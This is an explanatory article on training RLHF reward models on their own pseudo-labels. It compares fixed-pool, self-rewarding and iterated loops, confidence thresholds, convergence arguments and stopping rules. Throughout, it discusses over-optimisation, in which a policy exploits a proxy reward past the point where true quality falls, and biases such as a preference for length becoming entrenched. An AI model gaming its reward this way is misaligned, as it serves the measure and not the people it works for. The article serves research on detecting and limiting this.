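# When to stop training a reward model on its own labels: convergence, stopping rules and over-optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback

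## Reward models, self-labelling and over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits aims such as helpfulness and clarity, which nobody can write down as a rule but people recognise when they compare two answers. People cannot read every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgements and score answers in people's place. Human judgements are expensive, so several research groups have tried to supplement a small number of them with the reward model's own labels. The reward model labels more answers, and the researchers then train it on those labels, round after round. The first rounds usually help, but later ones help less and some do harm, so anyone who runs such a loop has to decide when to stop.

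### The RLHF pipeline

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting preference data, training a reward model and optimising a policy. Developers usually begin with a language model fine-tuned on worked examples to follow instructions. They sample two answers from it to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. The prompt, the two answers and the verdict make up a preference pair. The developers then train the reward model on many such pairs. It is typically a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Finally, they train the policy, the language model that writes the answers, to score well with the reward model. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), repeatedly makes small changes to the policy that raise the probability of high-scoring answers.

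Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this pipeline at OpenAI to build InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, collected rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF has since become one part of a longer process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF is used largely for style and preferences that are hard to quantify. No program can check these, so mistakes in the reward model easily go unnoticed.

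Most reward models turn scores into preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of two 88% and a gap of three 95%. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change it. A score on its own therefore means little, and scores from two reward models are not directly comparable. For that reason, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

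Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the answer the person chose. If the chosen answer scores one point higher than the other, this penalty is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the penalty is 1.31, and training on the human label narrows the gap and eventually reverses the model's ranking of the two answers.

Policy training needs a brake, because the reward model learned from answers that the starting policy wrote and is less reliable on answers of a different kind. The usual brake is a penalty on moving away from the start:

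training reward = R(answer) − β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)).

Here π is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the log ratio, log(π/π₀), over the current policy's own answers. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. An answer that has become ten times as likely has a log ratio of 2.3 nats.

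In best-of-n sampling, a simpler way to optimise against a reward model, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) went up to n = 12,500, which is still only 8.4 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a comparable gain, so KL divergence is useful for tracking one method but not for ranking different methods.

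### Pseudo-labels and where they come from

The most obvious reason to want fewer human labels is their cost. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, describe good preference data as extremely expensive and slow to collect, and expert labels as scarce. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance, so a small dataset is of little use. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%, so one annotator's judgement is weak evidence of what people in general prefer. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, add a more speculative worry that human feedback will become less informative as models approach human ability in a domain. Unlabelled answers, by contrast, are nearly free, because a language model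 can generate as many as needed.

A pseudo-label is a label that a model gives to an unlabelled example and then trains on. Such labels may be wrong, and *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) calls them "only pseudo-correct" compared with the true labels. A pseudo-label can be hard ("A is better") or soft ("A is better with probability 73%"). Researchers commonly keep only those for which the model's confidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance.

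Unlike human labels, hard pseudo-labels always favour the answer that the reward model already scores higher. Training on such a pair alone can therefore only widen the gap between the two scores. If the model ranks the pair wrongly, only what it learns from other pairs can correct the mistake.

Self-labelling is much older than language models. *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965) analysed a machine for detecting an unknown, fixed pattern. When a teacher supplied the right answers, the machine converged on the best possible detector. When it used its own output instead, it no longer did, though in any practical case it performed almost as well. More data of the same kind would not have closed the gap, because the result describes the machine's performance in the long run.

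Thirty years later Yarowsky, in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied the same principle to words with two meanings. One was "plant", which occurred 7,538 times in the texts. Yarowsky labelled only the occurrences near the word "life" (82) or "manufacturing" (106) and trained a classifier on these. The classifier then labelled the remaining occurrences, added those above a probability threshold to its training set, and was retrained, repeating the cycle until the unlabelled remainder stopped changing. Across twelve words, a version with briefly hand-checked starting clues averaged 95.5% accuracy, against 96.1% for a classifier trained on hand-labelled text. Another version reached 96.5% by adding outside knowledge about language that Yarowsky supplied, the rule that a word tends to keep one meaning throughout a document.

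Yarowsky also saw that a strong but misleading clue could become entrenched as a sign of the wrong meaning, because the labels it produced then counted as evidence for it. The algorithm therefore dropped a label whenever its probability fell back below the threshold, and Yarowsky varied the threshold at random to help remove such clues.

### Three kinds of loop

A round is one full pass of labelling, selecting and retraining. Current work on reward models uses three arrangements of rounds, distinguished by where the labels come from and whether the answers change from round to round.

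In a fixed-pool loop, the answers stay the same and the reward model relabels them each round. People label only an initial portion, which gives the seed labels. The seed model is the reward model trained on the seed labels alone. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a loop, called SSRM. Huang and colleagues' loop, SER, starts from human labels on 15% of the data. The rounds don't involve a policy. Huang and colleagues train one afterwards, using the finished reward model.

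In a self-rewarding loop, a single model writes answers and judges them. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built one on Meta's Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. In each round, the model writes four answers to every new prompt and scores each out of five. The best and worst answers form a preference pair, which the researchers discard if the scores are equal. They then train the model on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The updated model writes and judges the next batch. Yuan and colleagues began with human-written examples, whereas the more recent *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) starts from prompts alone.

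Iterated RLHF repeats the whole pipeline with new labels from outside. In each round of the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the latest policy generates pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a much larger model labels them in place of human judges. The researchers then train a new reward model and optimise the policy again. The remaining combination, outside labels on a fixed set of answers, is ordinary supervised training on a growing dataset.

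| Loop | Labels after the start | Answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-pool loop | The reward model's own | The same every round | He and colleagues; Huang and colleagues |
| Self-rewarding loop | The model's own | New every round | Yuan and colleagues |
| Iterated RLHF | Humans or a simulated judge | New every round | Wolf and colleagues |

Wolf and colleagues saw gains shrink after the third round, He and colleagues saw one of their models level off after the second, and Yuan and colleagues expected their own gains to run out eventually. The three loops differ in what a new round can add, so these similar reports probably don't establish a general rule of two or three rounds.

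A fixed-pool loop receives no new information about human preferences after the seed labels, so its later rounds can only spread what the seed model had already learned. Iterated RLHF receives new information every round about the answers that the latest policy has started to produce. Wolf and colleagues found that over-optimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds as their reward models came closer to the simulated judge. Because that finding depends on the judge, it is no reason to expect the same from a loop that supplies its own labels.

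In a self-rewarding loop, a bias in the scores can also change the answers. If the model slightly favours long answers, they win more pairs, and the next model writes longer ones and scores them with the same bias. In a fixed pool, the bias can still spread from label to label, but the answers cannot get longer.

### When the score and the aim part company

A call centre that rates its staff on how short their calls are will probably improve somewhat at first, as staff cut the small talk and callers wait less. If the pressure continues, staff begin to transfer difficult callers or hang up on them. The average call keeps getting shorter, but fewer problems get solved. Gao and colleagues cite the general principle, Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

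In RLHF the reward model's score is the proxy reward, the quantity that training optimises. The aim is to produce what people prefer, but measuring that continually would require an enormous number of human verdicts. Experimenters therefore use a gold reward, a score that they treat as the truth. Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters as gold, had it label pairs of answers, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then follow both scores at every stage without collecting more human verdicts. However, this design measures how far a proxy departs from another model, which is not quite the same as how far it departs from people's preferences. Coste and colleagues made the design somewhat more realistic by flipping a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

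Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where the gold reward begins to fall. A proxy score higher than the gold score is not by itself over-optimisation, because some gap appears almost from the start.

A plateau is a stretch of rounds in a self-labelling loop in which the reward model's measured quality changes by no more than the measurement error. Quality is usually measured as accuracy on a held-out set of pairs that have outside labels and have not been used for training. Whether the loop has reached a plateau depends partly on the size of this set, because a small set hides small changes.

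Drift is the movement of the model's judgements away from human preferences over successive rounds. It can continue during an apparent plateau, for instance when accuracy improves on one kind of prompt and declines on another, leaving the average unchanged. Collapse is a sharp loss of accuracy or variety late in training, often while the proxy reward is still rising. "Model collapse" usually refers to something more gradual. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) uses the term for the progressive damage from training models on self-generated output, which can end with a model losing the original distribution of its data.

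### Too many rounds and too many steps

Running too many rounds of self-labelling is a different mistake from training the policy for too many steps. An extra round of self-labelling changes the reward model, and any harm shows up as lower accuracy on the held-out set, possibly before anyone has trained a policy. An extra step of policy training leaves the reward model unchanged but moves the policy further from its starting point, and the harm shows up in the policy's answers. In the strict sense, over-optimisation refers only to this second kind of harm.

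Policies can over-optimise a reward model even if it was never trained on its own labels. Gao and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on labels taken directly from the gold model, with no added noise, and policies still over-optimised them. Conversely, keeping policy training short limits how far a policy follows a reward model that self-labelling has made worse, but does not correct the reward model.

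How far the two stopping decisions can be separated depends on the training loop. Huang and colleagues finish their rounds before training the policy, so each stage can have its own stopping point. In iterated RLHF the two stages alternate, and a policy over-optimised in one round generates the answers for the next. In the self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues, the decisions cannot be separated because the same model generates and judges the answers, and every round updates it for both tasks.

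## Running one round of self-training

SSRM and SER, both from 2024, are early versions of the fixed-pool loop. The researchers tested them on models such as Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, which newer models have long overtaken, so they are now partly of historical interest. But both teams described their steps in detail and compared the finished reward model with one trained on all the original labels, so their work is still a good illustration of what a round does.

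### SSRM

He and colleagues merged eight public preference datasets into about 700,000 pairs and hid most of the labels. Their reward model is a language model that reads a prompt with two answers and outputs the letter A or B. The probability it gives to that letter serves as its confidence. They shuffled the two answers so that the model could not learn to favour a position. The procedure then runs as follows:

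1. Train the model on the seed labels.
2. Use it to pick the better answer in every unlabelled pair.
3. Keep the verdicts with a probability of 0.8 or more.
4. Retrain on the seed labels plus the kept verdicts.
5. Return to step 2, for a preset number of rounds (three in the experiments).

Suppose a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Answer A recommends blotting the stain and rinsing it in cold water, and answer B recommends ironing it dry. The seed model prefers A with a probability of 74%, which is below the threshold, so the pair stays out of the first round's training set. After retraining on other pairs, perhaps including some about laundry, the model prefers A with a probability of 86%. The pair then enters the second round's training set with the label "A", which counts as much as a human label. If the probability later drops to 78%, the pair leaves again, because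 each round rebuilds the training set from the seed labels. If the model had preferred B with a probability of 86%, the pair would also have entered, but with the wrong label.

The threshold stays at 0.8 while the model's confidence rises, so the training set grows. With Llama 3 8B, about 8% of the unlabelled pairs passed in the first round and 47% in the third.

### SER

Huang and colleagues' reward model scores each answer separately from 0 to 1, and they interpret the score as the probability that the answer is good. After training the model on the seed labels, they select pairs with two filters. The first keeps a pair if one answer scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. If too few pairs pass (they consider 600 enough for one dataset), they switch to the second filter, which keeps pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.3, even if both answers look good or both look bad. If that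 also yields too few pairs, they stop the loop.

If the two wine answers score 0.62 and 0.41, they pass the first filter with a gap of only 0.21. Two good answers that score 0.90 and 0.65 pass neither filter, although their gap is larger. The second filter requires a wider gap than the first, although Huang and colleagues describe it as a way to learn finer distinctions. It adds pairs from the two ends of the scale.

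The retraining step uses a pairwise margin loss:

penalty = max(0, m − (R(better) − R(worse))).

Here R is the score, "better" means better according to the pseudo-label, and m is the target gap. If m were 0.5, the penalty for the wine pair would be 0.29. Once the gap reaches m, the penalty is zero and the pair has no further effect. The margin loss therefore limits how far a pseudo-label can widen a gap, unlike the logarithmic penalty used with the Bradley–Terry model, which never quite reaches zero.

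SER also trains each round on the previous round's training data, together with the newly selected pairs. This keeps the training set from shrinking when the filter changes, but a wrong label from the first round stays in the second even if the model now predicts the opposite. SSRM would drop or change that label.

### Results against full human labelling

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Huang and colleagues tested on held-out pairs from each dataset, while He and colleagues used RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Humans made the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a dataset published by Anthropic, and GPT-4 supplied the original labels in UltraFeedback.

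| Source | Model and test | Seed model | After the last round | All original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 52.44 | 62.54 | 65.76 |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, RewardBench | 68.83 | 84.19 | 86.21 |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, HH-RLHF | 56.9 | 68.56 | 70.45 |
| Huang and colleagues | Mistral 7B, HH-RLHF | 56.01 | 68.1 | 67.97 |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 2 13B, HH-RLHF | 59.47 | 70.26 | 71.11 |
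| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 62.54 | 74.46 | 73.92 |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Stack Overflow | 69 | 70.8 | 69 |

For Llama 3 8B, self-training closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap to full labelling on RewardBench and a similar share on HH-RLHF. Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset in the SER experiments, the average gain was 7.88 points, and the finished models were on average 0.3 points below full labelling. Five of the twelve beat full labelling, most by small margins. The comparison means little on Stack Overflow, because Llama 3 8B scored 69% both with 15% of the labels and with all of them.

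Huang and colleagues also used more human labels than the 15% figure suggests. Before training any reward model, they fine-tuned each language model on the preferred answers from a separate 30% of the data. The 15% is a share of the 65% set aside for reward modelling. In total, they used preference labels from about 40% of each dataset. The comparison with full labelling is still fair, since both reward models start from the same fine-tuned model.

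Since then, researchers have changed most parts of the loop. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu et al., 2026) and *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) use generative reward models, which write an assessment of the answers before giving a verdict. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei et al., 2026) trains reward models to predict the preferences of individual users. The evidence for some of these variations is much better than for others.

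### The initial model and its seed labels

He and colleagues gave Gemma 2B a quarter of the labels and Llama 3 8B only a sixteenth. Llama 3 8B had already reached 83.72% with a quarter, only 2.5 points below full labelling, so they expected self-training to add little to that. Starting from a sixteenth left more room for improvement, but it also makes the procedure look its best. Three rounds of self-training improved this model about as much as 131,000 further human labels.

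A weak seed model is a problem for a different reason, because more of its pseudo-labels are wrong, which He and colleagues name as a limitation of SSRM. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) found larger gains from self-training when the initial reward model was more accurate. The two findings are compatible, since a poor seed model probably loses more to wrong labels, and a very good one has less left to gain.

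Self-training can help even when there are many human labels. Huang and colleagues started Llama 3 8B from 60% of the human labels on HH-RLHF and reached 71.83% accuracy, compared with 70.45% when they used all the human labels without self-training. They also replaced the seed set of 15% of the human labels with labels from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model. Accuracy fell by less than a point, to 67.64%, while the estimated cost per example fell from 10 cents to 0.2 cents. The saving is worth the lost accuracy on this dataset, but the reward model then starts from GPT-4o's preferences, including any ways they differ from people's.

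### The confidence threshold

Raising the threshold gives fewer but more accurate pseudo-labels and excludes more of the difficult pairs. For reliability, He and colleagues set their threshold at 0.8. Huang and colleagues tried three values for each of their cut-offs and chose the loosest every time, so the best values might be looser still. They chose 0.55 (the strictest option was 0.75), 0.45 (strictest 0.25) and a gap of 0.3 (strictest 0.5).

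In the most direct test, Xu and colleagues varied the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human-rated answers, and accuracy changed by only 0.30 points. At 0.5, which in effect keeps every pair, accuracy was 0.19 points lower than at 0.6, the setting they chose. Pace and colleagues, however, gained further accuracy by discarding low-confidence pairs.

One reason for the disagreement may be that the same threshold means different things in different loops. In SSRM, 0.8 is the language model's own probability for a letter. Xu and colleagues instead fit a curve to each user's labelled comparisons, which converts a score into how often answers scoring that high were preferred. A model is right 80% of the time when its probability is 80% only if it is well calibrated. He and colleagues found that Gemma 2B was underconfident after seed training, so a threshold of 0.8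 probably discarded some verdicts that were reliable enough to keep. Checking how accurate the kept verdicts are on human-labelled pairs is a better way to choose the threshold than copying a number from another loop.

Filtering by confidence suits pseudo-labels better than human labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that keeping only the confident human comparisons made a reward model worse. Pace and colleagues cite this result and suggest that a person's choice between two nearly equal answers still carries information about human preferences, whereas the model's label for such a pair is close to a guess. Filtering also leaves too many easy pairs in the training set, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their own method.

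### Hard or soft labels

The difference between hard and soft labels is easiest to see in the size of the correction that a pair produces. With the logarithmic Bradley–Terry penalty, let p be the probability that the model currently gives to answer A, and let y be the label, where 1 means "A is better". The slope of the penalty with respect to the score gap is

p − y.

A negative slope means training widens the gap in favour of A. If the model prefers A with probability 0.86, the hard label y = 1 gives a slope of −0.14 and makes the model more certain. The soft label y = 0.86 gives a slope of zero, so a model that continues training on its own soft labels gets no update from them.

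He et al. justify their threshold by saying that self-training on all the pseudo-labels would return the same model. According to the formula, this is true for soft labels, but hard labels do change the model, and the pairs it was least sure of change it most. A pair at 81% has a slope of −0.19, while a pair at 99% has a slope of only −0.01. So when a model continues training from one round to the next, the accepted labels that are most likely to be wrong have the largest individual effect.

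Soft labels become useful when they come from a source other than the model being trained, such as an earlier version of it or an average of several models. They then convey how confident the source was as well as which response it preferred, and a wrong label at 81% does less damage than a wrong label treated as certain. It is unclear from the evidence here whether this helps a reward model in practice, because SSRM, SER, West-of-N, GRAM-R², ConsistRM and PerSPL all use hard labels.

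### Continuing or starting again

In the printed algorithm for SSRM, each round continues from the model that the previous round produced. In the experiments, however, He and colleagues restarted every round from the original language model and made a single pass over the new training set, because training a large language model for more than one pass tends to make it overfit, or memorise its training examples. Huang and colleagues instead keep training the same reward model from one round to the next.

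The choice between continuing and restarting affects how much the pseudo-labels change the model. If a continuing model already gives answer A an 86% chance of being preferred, its penalty on that pair is only 0.15. A restarted model begins near 50%, with a penalty of 0.69, and must still learn the preference. Restarting also removes whatever the model memorised in earlier rounds, although the pseudo-labels can reintroduce earlier mistakes. But restarting requires a complete training run in every round. For Llama 3 8B, one pass over the full dataset took He and colleagues 128 GPU-hours.

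Xu and colleagues restart training from random values each round, which takes little compute because they train only a small layer on top of a fixed 8-billion-parameter reward model. Their problem differs somewhat from SSRM's. In the main experiments, each user supplies between 9 and 150 labelled comparisons, and the shared pool contains single answers instead of pairs. A reward model trained on pairs is badly suited to judging single answers, because adding a constant to both scores in a pair does not affect training. Suppose the better and worse answers to one prompt score 101 and 100, and those to another score 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but the worse answer to the first prompt scores far above the better answer to the second.

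PerSPL therefore adds a penalty on the square of each labelled pair's average score, which pulls the pair's two scores towards +0.5 and −0.5. It then labels an answer as good or bad for a particular user if that user's calibration curve gives high enough confidence, and discards the rest. On HelpSteer2, it reached 71.6% for users whose comparisons were part of the main training, against 70.7% for the best competing method. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, where real users compare chatbots, it reached 83.0% against 81.3%.

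The centring penalty mattered far more than the threshold. In four settings on HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries, adding the pseudo-labelled answers lowered accuracy for these users by 2.9 to 6.5 points without the penalty and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it. But Xu and colleagues do not compare restarting with continuing, and neither do He and colleagues or Huang and colleagues. The argument for restarting is reasonable but has not yet been tested directly.

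### The same pool or fresh batches

With a fixed pool, a pair the model was unsure about in one round can enter the training set in the next, as the wine pair did. But the model also relabels pairs it has just trained on. If it was trained in round two to prefer A, its confidence in A in round three partly reflects that training. Fresh batches avoid this because the model has not seen the new pairs.

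Wang and colleagues used a fresh batch of examples in each round, and their loop also produced written reasons for the verdicts. They first trained a separate model to write an argument for a given verdict, using 40,500 pairs with human-written comparisons. They used this model to help add reasons to about a million labelled pairs, then trained the initial reward model on those pairs. Next they ran three rounds of self-training, each with 500,000 new unlabelled examples from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. In each round, the reward model judged every pair several times, and the loop kept the majority verdict unless its confidence was low. The separate model wrote a reason for each remaining verdict, a set of rules removed malformed reasons, and the reward model trained on everything collected up to that point.

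The version based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model notices subtle differences between answers. A generative reward model trained on the same labelled pairs scored 79.2%. On JudgeBench, a harder test covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the two models scored 81.0% and 76.9%. Some of these gains probably come from the written reasons for the labelled pairs rather than from the fresh batches. When Wang and colleagues varied the amount of training data up to 2.5 million examples, accuracy on RM-Bench rose most over the first 1.5 million, so new examples bring diminishing returns. Because the second model writes an argument for whichever verdict it receives, a wrong verdict that passes the filters enters the training set with a plausible justification.

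Fresh answers also help less if they come from different language models than the labelled answers did. Xu and colleagues tested this on simulated users, with a fifth of the labels deliberately flipped. The pseudo-labels added 3.21 points when the unlabelled answers came from the same six models as the labelled ones, but only 0.66 points when they all came from two other models.

### Current labels or an average over past rounds

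SSRM replaces all its labels in every round, so a temporary error in the model immediately becomes training data. ConsistRM reduces this risk by keeping a record of past labels for each pair. The reward model judges the pair eight times, and each verdict counts as −1 for A or +1 for B. The loop adds the average verdict to the average of the pair's past labels, and the sign of the total gives the new label. Suppose the current model prefers B by five verdicts to three, an average of +0.25, while the past labels were A, A and B, an average of −0.33. The total is −0.08, so the new label is A. If the total is zero, the pair gives no training signal.

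The model then learns by reinforcement, with a reward of +1 for a verdict that matches the label and −1 for one that does not. A written assessment with a matching verdict also gets a small bonus if it closely resembles the others for the same pair. Liang and colleagues found that ConsistRM raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five public tests of reward models from 70.9 to 73.5. Reinforcement learning on human labels reached 72.5, and a method that uses only the current majority verdict reached 71.7.

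Removing the past labels from ConsistRM lowered the score to 70.4, slightly below the untrained starting model. Removing the current verdicts and keeping the past labels lowered it only to 72.3. Under the method's formula, that second version can never revise a label, because the average of the past labels always agrees with the first one. So labels fixed at the start did better than new labels from the latest model, and a combination of the two did best. This is a warning for anyone running several rounds, since most loops repeat the relabelling.

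Liang and colleagues present ConsistRM as training without human labels, but they used human labels to choose the training pairs, removing every pair on which all eight of the initial model's verdicts were correct. About 9.5% of the pseudo-labels were wrong late in training, but these errors did little harm. When they removed the wrong labels and trained again, the average score went from 73.5 to 73.3.

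### Which pairs to build

A self-training loop that generates new answers can also choose which ones to compare. Pace and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained an initial reward model on half of the human comparisons, then applied plain self-training, in which the policy writes two summaries and the initial model picks the better one. Accuracy on held-out human comparisons fell from 70.9% to 70.2%. With only two summaries per post, many pairs were nearly equal, and the model had to label them all.

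The West-of-N method, whose name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N", has the policy write 64 answers and pairs the best with the worst. The two usually differ a great deal, so even an imperfect reward model tends to rank them correctly. Accuracy rose to 72.5%, compared with 69.5% when the best answer was paired with a random one, so having one good answer in the pair was not enough.

Pace and colleagues also prove that if the initial model's preference probabilities are never off by more than ε, the chance that the pair has the right label approaches at least 1 − 2ε as N grows, or 80% for ε = 0.1. The proof assumes that some pairs of answers exist on which the true preference is certain. It also assumes that the error bound holds for every answer. This is a strong assumption, because picking the highest of 64 scores favours answers that the model scores too highly. Pace and colleagues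 saw no sign of this problem with up to 64 answers.

Part of the improvement may come from the model that chose the pairs, which compares two answers directly and was itself 72.5% accurate. The 70.9% figure is for a model that scores answers one at a time, as the final reward model does. The final model therefore only matched the accuracy of the model that chose the pairs. This is still a practical gain, since policy training needs a model that can score a single answer.

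The policy's summaries are also closer than those in the human dataset to what the reward model will later score. Pace and colleagues measured this by using each reward model to select the best of 64 summaries and comparing that summary with an ordinary one from the starting policy. A separate preference model rated the selected summary higher 85.2% of the time with the initial reward model and 90.4% with West-of-N. When they ran further rounds with new summaries from the latest policy, the gain in accuracy on the human comparisons shrank, but the selected summaries continued to improve.

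## Why successive rounds stop changing the model

In the SSRM experiments, Gemma 2B gained 6.9 points on RewardBench between the first and second rounds, but only 0.3 points between the second and third. He et al. suggest that the model had reached the limit of what it could learn. That is possible, but a model can also stop changing because its labels only repeat its existing preferences, or because too few new pairs pass the filter. A larger model might help in the first case, and new answers or a different filter might help in the other two. In all three cases, many of the labels can still be wrong.

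### Labels that repeat the model's verdicts

If a pool has three pairs and each can be labelled A or B, there are eight ways to label the pool, and only one is correct. If the reward model is flexible enough to learn any of the eight, it will perfectly learn whichever labelling it produces in one round and produce it again in the next. All eight labellings, including the one that is wrong about every pair, are therefore fixed points, meaning that another round leaves them unchanged.

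The same holds for a large pool. If a model labels 7,000 of 10,000 pairs correctly and the next model learns all 10,000 labels, the next model makes the same 3,000 mistakes. It agrees with 100% of its training labels and 70% of people's labels.

Hard labels make the model more confident, but if it learns all of them, none of its verdicts change and its accuracy stays the same. This supports He and colleagues' case for a filter.

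Self-training can therefore improve accuracy only if the new model changes some of the old model's verdicts. Suppose a reward model usually prefers answers that give a source, but it got one pair wrong because the better answer, which gave a source, was oddly formatted. If retraining teaches the general preference without the exception, the new model gets that pair right. The filter makes this more likely by keeping uncertain verdicts out of the training set, and training for only a single pass over the data makes the model less likely to memorise exceptions. Human seed labels also help, since they can contradict a mistaken pattern. But retraining can remove a correct exception just as easily as a mistaken one. Once the model reproduces every label in its training set and the filter admits no new ones, further rounds no longer change its verdicts.

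### Running out of useful pairs

A pair is useful only if it passes the confidence threshold and training on it can still change the model noticeably. Few pairs meet both conditions for long. Suppose a pool holds 100 pairs and the threshold is 80%. The model's confidence is 99% on 60 pairs, 85% on ten, and 60% on the remaining 30. If training uses the logarithmic penalty and continues from the same model each round, the penalty's slope has size 0.01 for each pair at 99% and 0.15 for each pair at 85%. The total is 2.1, of which the ten pairs at 85% contribute 1.5. If the next round raises those ten to 98%, the total drops to 0.8. The 30 uncertain pairs contribute nothing unless training on the others raises the model's confidence in them above the threshold.

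A loop that restarts from the original language model has to relearn even the easy pairs, so it converges instead when its training set stops changing. For Gemma 2B, the number of pseudo-labelled pairs went from about 135,000 in the first round to 231,000 in the second and 228,000 in the third. More than half of the unlabelled pairs were still below the confidence threshold, but another round added only about as many pairs to the training set as it removed.

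In SER, gains increased again after a change of filter. The first round brought the largest gain, 4.54 points on average, and generally selected the most pairs. The second round used the same filter and brought the smallest gain, and Llama 2 13B lost accuracy on UltraFeedback. For the third round, Huang and colleagues switched to the filter based on the gap between two scores, and accuracy rose further. Stopping after the second round would have missed this improvement, because the first filter had reached its limit but the model had not.

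Huang and colleagues treat a shortage of pairs under both filters as a sign of convergence, but the filters measure only how far apart the scores are, not whether they are right. The loop would therefore stop if all the scores drifted towards 0.5, however much the model still had to learn, and would continue if the model became confident and wrong about thousands of pairs.

### The convergence theorem for SER

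Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that the rounds converge. They treat each answer as either good or bad and assume that the seed model is right more than half the time. They also assume that, in every round, the verdicts that pass the confidence filter are right with probability at least α, where α > 0.5. The theorem states that, under these assumptions, accuracy never falls from one round to the next and approaches a limit at least as high as the seed model's accuracy.

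The proof proceeds round by round. Since most of the kept labels are right, training on them reinforces correct verdicts, and the next model is supposed to be at least as accurate as the last. If accuracy never falls, it must approach a limit, because it cannot exceed 100%. That last step is standard mathematics, but mostly correct labels do not guarantee that accuracy never falls. Labels that are more than 50% right may still be less accurate than the current model.

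Suppose a model judges 1,000 answers and gets 700 right. It is confident about 400 of the 1,000, where it judges long answers good and short ones bad, and it is right about 220 of these, or 55%. It judges the other 600 by their content and gets 480 right. Both of the theorem's assumptions hold in this example.

The next model trains on the 400 kept labels. The length rule fits all of them, so the new model may well learn it and apply it to every answer. If it does, and the rule is also right 55% of the time on the other 600 answers, the new model gets 550 of the 1,000 right. Accuracy then falls from 70% to 55%, even though the round met every condition of the theorem.

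A real loop will usually do better than this, because confident verdicts tend to be more accurate than uncertain ones and the seed labels would probably count against the length rule. But the proof uses neither fact. Raising α to 0.9 would not be enough either. The current model produced the kept labels, so it would already be right on 90% of those answers. Overall accuracy rises only if training on them improves the verdicts on other answers, and the theorem has no assumption about that.

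The second assumption already includes much of what a convergence proof should establish. The main danger in self-training is that wrong labels in one round make the confident verdicts less reliable in the next. The theorem rules this out by assuming reliable labels in every round, but a self-trained model's error can fall for several rounds and then rise again. The drop for Llama 2 13B on UltraFeedback is an exception to the guarantee that accuracy never falls, unless it was measurement noise. Huang and colleagues write that their method still needs a rigorous theoretical analysis.

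The model might keep changing even if its accuracy did approach a limit. For example, a loop could alternate between two models that are each correct on 70% of the pairs but make different mistakes. Gemma 2B showed a milder version of this between the second and third rounds of SSRM. Its average score on RewardBench moved by only 0.3 points, but its safety score rose by 4.4 points while its scores on reasoning and difficult chat questions fell by 1.8 and 1.4 points.

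### How self-rewarding sharpens a model

In a self-rewarding loop, the answers change along with the labels, so a fixed pool is no longer there to run out. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simplified loop in which the model does not write any verdicts. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it:

r(answer) = log π(answer).

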